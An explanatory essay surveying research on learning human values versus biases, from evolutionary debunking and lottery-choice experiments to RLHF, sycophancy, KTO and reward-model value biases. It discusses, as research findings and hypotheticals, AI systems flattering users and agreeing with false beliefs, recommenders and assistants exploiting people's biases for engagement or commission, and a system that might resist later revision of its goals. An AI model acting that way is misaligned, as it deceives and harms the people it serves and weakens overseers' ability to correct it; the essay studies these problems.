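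It is less clear that the arguments work against values, meaning things people care about for their own sake. Human boredom also evolved, yet Yudkowsky considers it essential, so a system that deleted values because they evolved would delete some of those he most feared losing. His view is consistent if boredom matters because people care about novelty, rather than because it detects some fact about the universe.

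Dale and Saad reply that making values depend on people's attitudes does not fully protect those values from being undermined by their evolutionary origins. Suppose someone believes wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief after learning how it evolved. The belief is then mistaken by the standard of their own informed reflection. Evolutionary history therefore works like any other fact in a full-information account, removing a value only if the person would stop holding it after learning that history.

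Although they take these arguments seriously, Dale and Saad would rather AI systems change their values too little than too much. Mishandling even one such argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, and handling them well would not make a dangerous system safe. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals because it came from tribal instincts might go on to reject people's special concern for friends and family. Changing too little is also easier to fix, as long as people can still correct the system.

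They therefore suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. Suppose each of three members has a 10 percent chance of falling for a bad argument. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three fall for it is 0.1 percent. But if each has a 70 percent chance of accepting a good argument, all three would accept it only about a third of the time.

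Both figures depend on the members making different mistakes. In their toy example, Dale and Saad give three copies of GPT-4 different philosophies. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes whatever philosophy they are given, which could bring the chance of a joint error much closer to 10 percent. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach is much less appealing where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

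### What else a system can do with a list of biases

A system must identify a bias before it can correct it, and it could also use that knowledge to exploit people. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that an AI that knows people's biases is more dangerous than one that knows their values. To achieve its goals, a system that knows only a person's values has to offer them something they want, while a system that knows only their biases has to exploit those biases.

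They simulate a service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000, and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, such as the genre. Five more are tricks that work on the user's irrational side, such as cliffhangers. Let $\Delta_R$ measure how badly a video matches the user's tastes, and $\Delta_p$ how badly its tricks match the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user finishes it is

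$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

but its value to the user is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, compared with zero for doing something else. The tricks affect what people watch without adding anything to what they get from it. Two invented videos show the consequence.

| Video | $\Delta_R^2$ | $\Delta_p^2$ | Chance of finishing | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good match, weak tricks | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | +5 |
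| Poorer match, strong tricks | 0.12 | 0.12 | 79% | −2 |

A service designed to maximize completed views picks the second video. In the simulation, averaged over 150 users, a service of this kind with information on users' tastes and weaknesses got people to finish about 77 percent of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 points. A service that chose whatever each user would most enjoy got people to finish 46 percent and left them better off by about 3 points.

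Gorman and Armstrong also tested services that aimed for completed views but started with information about only the user's tastes or only the user's weaknesses. Both kinds were equally good at getting views. At first, users lost much less with the service that started with their tastes, but its recommendations got worse as it learned their weaknesses from their behavior. Eventually, all the services that aimed for completed views approached the same loss of 2.4 points.

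The harm in this model comes from the goal of getting views. An assistant that really worked for the house owner could use its knowledge of her biases to warn her about a pushy buyer. Gorman and Armstrong answer that no system begins with the right goal. Engineers will have to try normative assumptions and revise them after seeing what the system does. A system that understands human weaknesses early in this process could become powerful before it has the right goal, and might resist later revisions.

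*AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) concludes that a system should learn preferences labelled as preferences, but not biases labelled as biases. The simulation suggests that this gives only temporary protection, since a system that knows what people want and watches what they do can infer much about their biases. The extra time could still be valuable if developers used it to get the goal right.

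To correct people's preferences, an AI assistant must estimate their biases, and the same estimates can be used to exploit them. For example, to correct the price a homeowner asks for her house, the assistant must first estimate her endowment effect, which is how much more she values the house because she owns it. If a property company supplied the assistant and earned a commission on every sale, it could profit from that estimate. The assistant could arrange a free month in a new flat, with her name on the door and her own furniture inside, so that she would start to feel the flat was hers.

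## What people choose when shown their own inconsistencies

An assistant that suspects a bias could also show the person its evidence. Suppose a homeowner asks £700,000 for her house but values it at £307,000 when she imagines choosing afresh. The assistant can show her both prices. If she then lowers her price, ownership was probably distorting it. If she says she wants more because she raised her children there, the higher price may express a value.

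Economists have run tests like this since the 1960s, mostly with lotteries. Decision theory has exact rules for choosing between lotteries. People often break these rules, and it is fairly easy to show someone where.

### Savage changes his mind

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, to make some hypothetical choices. In a standard version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

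| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice: C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, since A guarantees a fortune, and then D over C. This breaks Savage's own sure-thing principle, which holds that a result should not affect a choice if it would be the same whichever option one took. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A and B, and the same under C and D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. In terms of utility, choosing A over B means that

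$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and choosing D over C means exactly the reverse. No utility function over money fits both. A value learner would have to treat one choice as an error, or else describe the outcomes in more detail, so that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain fortune counts as worse than merely winning nothing.

Savage made the forbidden pair of choices, thought about them in this way, and switched to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", but Allais thought the original choices were reasonable for a prudent person. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine this episode in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* because behavioural economists often assume that other people's violations are errors of the same kind.

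Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the disagreement in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the two choices, showed each person an argument against the choices they had made, and let everyone choose again. More people still broke the principle than followed any other pattern.

That was a small sample making imaginary choices. But Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, say later experiments with real payments confirmed the result. In one of these, researchers in Osnabrück tested 147 people. Of the 60 who broke the principle at first, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument. The number of people breaking the principle therefore hardly changed, from 60 to 61.

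The type of violation did change. At first, people broke the principle about equally often in each direction. By the end, 50 of the 61 did so in the way that Allais defends, and only 11 in the opposite way, for which nobody seems to have an argument. This is some evidence that a liking for certainty can survive reflection while a random slip does not. It also shows how much the result depends on which arguments people are shown. A system given only Savage's argument would have recorded 32 corrected mistakes and missed that Allais's argument could move a similar number of people the other way.

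### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six standard rules of rational choice, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between actual lotteries. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had picked, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Chance determined which decision counted for payment, so picking a rule could affect what participants earned.

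In one typical conflict, a person picks a 20 percent chance of $10 over a 40 percent chance of $6 when a 20 percent chance of $7 is also available. When the $7 lottery is removed, the same person picks the 40 percent chance of $6. This breaks a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing an option the person did not choose should not change the choice.

About 85 percent of participants picked each standard rule, but they broke it about as often as those who didn't pick it. To test whether people would go along with any rule, the experiment also offered the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about one in ten participants picked these.

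| What people did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistakes by the participants' own standards. This interpretation calls for some caution, because people also changed a fifth of their choices to fit rules that make no sense (right-hand column). In a follow-up with 500 people online, the researchers tested only the independence rule, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and changed them equally often to fit the opposite rule.

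*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data so that people with many conflicts no longer counted for more. When revising their choices, participants clearly favoured the standard rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The paper also reports a test of the second rule on 451 new participants online. On average, people who had picked the rule and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than in the original experiment. About half of the new participants also picked the opposite rule, so many of them probably hadn't understood it.

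Bayle and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people rarely correct violations of the independence rule. People may reject the rule, as Allais did, or they may not follow the explanation of it, since the rule involves mixing one lottery with another. The violation looks like a value in the first case and a bias in the second, but the person leaves the choice unchanged in both. An assistant that treated every unchanged choice as a value would make a retention error whenever someone kept a choice because the assistant's explanation was too hard to follow.

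### The same behaviour, a different verdict

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the design of the Ohio experiment had exaggerated support for the rules. It included silly opposites that made the sensible rules look better, and it let participants reconsider a rule only if they had already picked it. So they removed the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and let all 237 participants in Bonn revise everything. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

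They then left out everyone who had not picked the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done.

| Rule | Intentional share, all participants | Intentional share, only those who first picked the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lottery with better chances of winning at least any given amount (dominance) | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Treat lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same chances | 75% | 45% |
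| Ignore a prize that both lotteries pay with the same chance | 91% | 63% |

Both columns describe the same behaviour and differ only in which participants they include. The higher figures have a weakness too, because around 70 percent of the intentional cases came from people who had rejected the rule from the beginning, and a bored participant in that group could be counted as intentional by changing nothing. Boredom probably matters in such experiments. In a version of the Ohio experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33 percent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65 percent at the last.

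How a question looks on the screen can matter even more. In an experiment in Bonn, one lottery offered a 20 percent chance of €30 and a 42 percent chance of €9. The other was worse, because it offered the same chance of €30 but only a 38 percent chance of €9. But the display showed what each lottery would pay on the same draw, and on 20 out of 100 draws the better lottery paid nothing while the worse one paid €30. Across two questions of this kind, 52 percent of participants picked a worse lottery at least once. None of the 112 other people who saw simple lists of prizes and chances picked a worse lottery.

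The first display may have confused people, or it may have given them a reason to avoid the better lottery, which may be sensible for someone who hates seeing that they missed a prize. About half of the final choices in Bonn fit each explanation.

### Reconsidering retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) found in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that people were much more willing to correct themselves. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investment choices that would determine how much they had to spend each year from age 65. Some questions presented the same investments in two ways, for example as a series of gambles and as a single gamble with the same overall chances. If a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time. The student could then change either answer, both or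 neither.

Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Their rate of inconsistency between versions of the same question fell from 22.4 percent at the start to 8.4 percent at the end. Circular preferences fell from 38.1 percent of possible cases to 5.3 percent. The researchers had made each rule as easy to understand as they could, partly by using only chances of 25 and 50 percent. This may explain some of the difference from the other experiments.

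One kind of inconsistency did not decline. It involved letting a choice depend on things that could have happened but didn't. If endorsement is a good test, this is the best candidate here for something people care about. It is close to the regret that Herweg and colleagues had in mind.

The students' aversion to risk did not change systematically either, although the estimates are noisy. The random error in their choices fell by about 70 percent. This matters for value learning because risk aversion is one of the preferences that people most often dismiss as a bias, yet it apparently persisted in these students after their inconsistencies were removed.

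### Recommendations for the person one would like to be

People who stay up late watching videos usually know, without being told, that what they click on differs from what they would like to click on. The wish to click on different things is a meta-preference, and a recommendation service could follow it.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) describes an experiment with 6,488 people. The researchers built systems that made personalized recommendations in real time, based on either people's actual preferences or the preferences they would ideally have. People clicked somewhat less on recommendations based on their ideal preferences, but they felt better off, thought they had spent their time better, and were willing to pay more.

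Unlike the lottery experiments, this evidence concerns what happens after a system acts on the preferences people endorse. The result agrees with Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, in which a video service got more views by making its users worse off. Gorman and Armstrong knew what each video was worth to the simulated user, though, while the researchers here had to rely on what people reported. Somebody who wishes they read more about science may call an hour of it time well spent partly because they think they should. Participants' willingness to pay makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

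A service can also try to infer what people would endorse without asking them. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests observing behaviour over a longer period, or training on users who are already in a desirable state, such as safer drivers or happier people. Training on happier people could easily lead to a deletion error, because they may enjoy different things from unhappy people. A lonely person who listens to sad songs, for example, may get more from them than from the music cheerful people choose.

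### How much an endorsement is worth

People like to appear consistent, and when an experimenter shows them a contradiction, it can seem like a hint to change their answers. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that every test of this kind has this problem. As a check, they also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Those who attended both sessions revised 46.0 percent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 percent of the consistent ones, so they were not changing answers at random. But people who wanted to look consistent would show the same difference, because they would have no reason to change answers that already agreed.

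One result from Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study fits this worry. People with below-average scores on a reasoning test changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. One might expect the opposite if people revised their choices mainly because they understood the rule better, but Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the pattern has several possible explanations.

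Some simple arithmetic shows what an imperfect test can do for the house owner's assistant. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her attachment is a value. Suppose also that someone shown both prices would disown a real value 20 percent of the time, out of embarrassment, and a bias 50 percent of the time. If she disowns her price, the probability that it expresses a value becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

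This is still above the 24 percent threshold for refusing £400,000, so her embarrassed laugh is not a good enough reason to sell. If she disowned the price again a month later, the probability would fall to about 19 percent if the two answers were independent, but they wouldn't be, since whatever embarrassed her the first time could do so again.

A deeper difficulty is that, if she had no settled view before the assistant asked, the order and wording of its questions would partly determine what she values. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices which broke a rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to what the rule recommended. This person may have wanted those options all along, or may have had no settled preference until then. Infante and colleagues' SuperReasoner, who has no reason to prefer cake to fruit, would have no settled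 preference either. A preference formed in response to a question can still be real from then on, but it is not evidence about the earlier choices.

The stakes in these experiments were also low. The Ohio students earned about $14 on average, half of it for showing up, and the Cornell students were imagining a retirement more than 40 years away. Nobody had to give up anything they loved. It is much easier to admit a mistake about a 20 percent chance of $10 than to admit having spent ten years in the wrong house.

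These methods suit the hard cases in which a person gives two answers to what may be the same question. The house owner can compare her two prices, and the woman who gives almost as much for 100 flood victims as for 10,000 can compare her two donations. A patient can say before the operation whether a change of wording should matter. Impatience is harder to handle this way, because a dieter may answer differently at breakfast than outside the donut shop.

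A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient to save five has no inconsistency to be shown, and neither does a rider who wants to feel a little afraid on a perfectly safe ride. Both would endorse their preferences, but that would not settle whether those preferences are biases. A slave owner in 1700 with consistent preferences would also have had no inconsistency to correct.

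## What present AI systems learn from biased feedback

Participants in those experiments could review and change their choices. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually choose once, and developers train on whatever they chose. Training therefore keeps some doubtful preferences and loses others, often without anybody deciding which.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of good answers. Next, they fit a reward model to raters' choices between answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization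 (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

If training worked perfectly, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ would end up proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this last stage, $r$ is the learned score and $\beta$ is how hard the developers push. The Boltzmann optimiser in the railway example reweighted states in the same way.

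Suppose the chatbot would agree with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time before this stage, and 60 percent of raters prefer the answer that agrees to the one that corrects the user. The reward model then gives agreement a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Training can turn this slight preference among raters into a strong tendency to agree. After training, the chatbot agrees 39 percent of the time if $\beta = 1$, 76 percent if $\beta = 5$ and 96 percent if $\beta = 10$.

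*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that when training changes a model only slightly, agreement with false beliefs grows if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Which answers score higher depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer them, not on the share of comparisons they win. For example, raters might prefer agreement 60 percent of the time over each of nine corrections, but only 1 percent of the time over a tenth that is exceptionally good. Agreement would then win about 54 percent of comparisons overall, but corrections would have a slightly higher average score.

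The Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish a consistent bias from a strong preference, so the reward model gives higher scores to whatever the raters consistently favor. When they favor it because of a bias, this is a retention error. The model can also treat means as ends, as Marklund and colleagues showed. Biases can come from the rater's state rather than the content of the answers, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines these.

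The same procedure also discards preferences, because one reward model has to represent everyone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, deferring to experts or airing unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction raters cannot express when they can only choose between two answers.

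### Sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

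Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement more generally. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or objection, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

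It is less clear that raters are mainly to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used an AI grader to measure how much the answers in three datasets of human comparisons agreed with the user. The last column covers cases where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. It gives the margin, in percentage points, by which the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one.

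| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and point out that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right, which is a good reason not to treat every preference for agreement as a bias. But a weak preference can still matter a lot after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections, almost the same lean as in the example above.

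Earlier stages of training may contribute more to sycophancy than preference training does. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. On all three tests, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92 percent of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models had seen 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training.

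Raters may still be partly responsible. In all three models, the answers that won comparisons were on average more sycophantic than those that lost, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models, which had themselves gone through preference training, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. The small models could have learned raters' biases from these seemingly good answers.

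Replacing the raters with an AI judge might not help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. Emphasising these values rather than playing them down raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising the rate by about 7 points across 14 models. An assistant that knows the house owner well might therefore be less likely to tell her that £400,000 is a generous offer.

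### Do users want to hear that they are right?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement and two to be sycophantic to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate assistant was right 81.9 percent of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6 percent and the most sycophantic one 8.7 percent. Yet the 398 participants in the paper's two user studies rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

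A developer who trained on those ratings would make the assistant less accurate. But the ratings don't show that the participants were mistaken. One group discussed matters of opinion such as the four-day working week, and the other wrote emails that were about equally good whichever assistant had helped. Greater factual accuracy was of little help in these tasks, and people can reasonably value being treated with respect. A wish for respect becomes a bias only when it leads someone to prefer a falsehood that they would reject if they recognised it.

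Users also don't seem to want unlimited agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a decision, covering 30 kinds of decision in all, and then let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. But people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had the chatbot than if they didn't. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to move them apart. A more sycophantic version brought people less close together, and they found it less useful and less enjoyable.

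This somewhat supports Armstrong's view that keeping a bias does little harm. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts that come with it. However, their participants made short decisions in an experiment, and somebody in distress who asks a chatbot about their marriage every night may not discount flattery as well.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrow correction, which subtracts a penalty from an answer's score only if the answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' lean, and the chatbot would agree 30 percent of the time, as it did before. This stops the last stage of training from making sycophancy worse, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy learned in earlier stages. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to decide which beliefs are false.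 Reference works can settle factual questions such as the capital of Australia, but they can't settle questions of personal value, such as what a house is worth to the woman who raised her children in it.

### Building a bias in on purpose

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Contextual AI based a training method on known human biases. They called it Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory. According to that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, are less sensitive to further changes as gains or losses grow, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

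KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since training began, and let $z$ be the average drift of the chatbot's answers, which acts as the reference point. Training raises the total of

$$\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big)\ \text{for good answers and}\quad \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big)\ \text{for bad ones,}$$

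where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry function and $\beta$ controls how quickly it levels off. For a good answer, moving $\beta(r-z)$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to $\sigma$, but moving it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.15. Setting $\lambda_U$ to 2 and $\lambda_D$ to 1 would make bad answers count double, which is loss aversion. The default sets both weights to 1, so in practice KTO often uses the reference point and the levelling off but leaves out the extra weight on losses.

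Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO and similar methods already contain some of these biases by accident, and that this partly explains the methods' success. Their own method, KTO, matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and widely used training software now includes it. In 2025 they extended the idea to the way people misjudge probabilities.

KTO's inclusion of loss aversion is not necessarily a retention error. If one dangerous answer hurts people more than one good answer helps them, a chatbot should put more weight on avoiding the dangerous answer than on giving the good one. The problem is the labels, because KTO treats a thumbs-down for an unwelcome truth the same as one for a mistake.

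### Taking a bias out

Most deliberate correction targets features that seem to have little to do with quality. The usual example is length. Models trained on preferences tend to produce and favour long answers, so developers may subtract points for each extra word. This treats every preference for length as a bias. People who like padding would lose nothing of value, but the same penalty would also hurt somebody who wants every step of a recipe.

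Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to avoid this. They are concerned with training in repeated rounds, in which a model writes new answers, a scoring system picks the better ones, and the model learns from the result. If 60 percent of the original choices favoured detail and 40 percent favoured brevity, this loop may gradually teach the model to be detailed every time. Their method tries to keep the original mix, in four steps:

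1. GPT-4o guesses which features decided each human choice, from a list of 25 that includes clarity, conciseness and vividness.
2. A classifier learns to predict the features that suit a new prompt.
3. The method adjusts those predictions until their overall mix matches the mix in the human data.
4. GPT-4o turns the chosen features into written instructions, and the chatbot answers under those instructions in the next round of training.

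After four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 for repeated DPO and 1,689 for repeated DPO with a length penalty. On a standard test that adjusts for length, the new method won 15.2 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, against 13.1 percent for repeated DPO and 12.2 percent with the length penalty. It also got better at recognising harmless and honest answers, while the methods that didn't preserve the mix got worse. The third step seems to matter, since the win rate fell to 12.5 percent without it.

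Preserving the mix is close to what Armstrong recommends. It protects the 40 percent who like brevity without anyone having to decide whether they are right, but it also protects biases. If a tenth of the original choices came from a liking for confident nonsense, the method would aim to keep that share at a tenth, which stops training from amplifying the bias but doesn't remove it. The method also cannot protect a preference missing from the list, and Kim and colleagues warn that a fixed list cannot remove every bias.

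### When a value and a surface preference coincide

An assistant sees someone repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain the treatment. By coincidence, all of these doctors work in family medicine. The assistant could learn that this person wants to understand their options, or that they like family doctors. These two lessons lead to different recommendations when a specialist who explains things well is available.

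*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns a user's deep values, such as justice or not harming others, or their shallow preferences, such as formal or informal language. The model first reads up to 40 choices in which a value and a preference are paired. For example, the user always prefers a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The model then predicts whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. If it predicts the first, it has followed the value rather than the preference for formal language.

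In more than 100,000 trials, nine models followed the deeper value over the surface preference only 30 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and extra examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the figure to 33 percent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent. In each wrong prediction, the model made two errors, dropping the deeper value and keeping the surface preference.

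The user's choices fit both explanations perfectly, so an answer counted as wrong may not be a mistake. A user who always picks the formal option may really care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues count the deep value as the right answer because of a plausible normative assumption, and they accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. Participants in the validation studies already knew which value the user preferred, so those studies don't show how well people would do on the models' task. The models also only read the examples in a prompt and weren't retrained. All nine, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well behind the leading systems.

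The result is still a warning for anyone who relies on a model's guess about why a person chose something. It suggests that in doubtful cases these models favoured whatever was easiest to see in the text. For the house owner, that might be the price she keeps quoting rather than the memories she rarely mentions.

### Values that no rater supplied

Some errors in a reward model come from the language model it was built on, rather than from the raters' values or biases. Developers usually start with an existing language model, which has already absorbed patterns from its training text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of these models on the same human preferences,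 but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top score to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

Ten leading reward models showed the same pattern over a larger vocabulary. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap shrank with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove it. A third family of models, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. A different team had trained another pair of reward models by a method that preserves more of the original model, and that pair still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

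Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers, which are very unlike ordinary conversation, and the models they trained themselves were fairly small. But their finding exposes a gap in most plans for correcting feedback. A developer could remove every bias from the raters' choices and still end up with a reward model that gives more weight to freedom than the raters do. Checking the comparisons would not reveal the problem, because it comes from elsewhere.

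### What the developers intend

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. (Carlsmith's definition of value fragility appears above.) OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

Under the January 2026 version of the constitution, Claude should attend to what a user wants right now, the goals behind the request, and "the long-term flourishing of the user". Askell and colleagues use a mild form of idealisation to judge reliance on Claude, accepting it when the person would endorse it on reflection. Somebody who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but somebody who has said they want to improve should get help with learning. Askell and colleagues also regard moralising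 and paternalism as disrespectful. If an adult wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should lean towards respecting that choice.

OpenAI gives its models less of a role in deciding what is good for people. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Its reasons are human autonomy and intellectual freedom. In the version introduced with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025, an assistant may politely push back on requests that go against the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. It judges those interests from the context and the user's broader goals, not from what an idealised user would endorse.

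Both companies also set limits that users cannot remove, somewhat like the floor Kazeev and Phan propose. Within those limits, the two policies would often lead to the same behaviour. If the house owner asked for help with a letter refusing a £400,000 offer, either assistant could mention what similar houses sell for and then write the letter. The assistants might differ if she came back every evening to hear that she was right to refuse. Claude would have to consider whether she would endorse that habit on reflection, while an assistant under the Model Spec would look for a conflict with goals she had mentioned.

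A written policy affects a model's behavior only if training follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for GPT-4o. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

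## Methods that keep preferences and still allow correction

A penalty on long answers treats everyone who likes them the same way. In 2019 Armstrong published a plan for judging preferences one at a time. It collects a person's small preferences, adjusts them according to the person's own meta-preferences, and combines the results into a single utility function. He estimated a little over a 10 percent chance that this plan would lead to safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

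### From small preferences to one utility function

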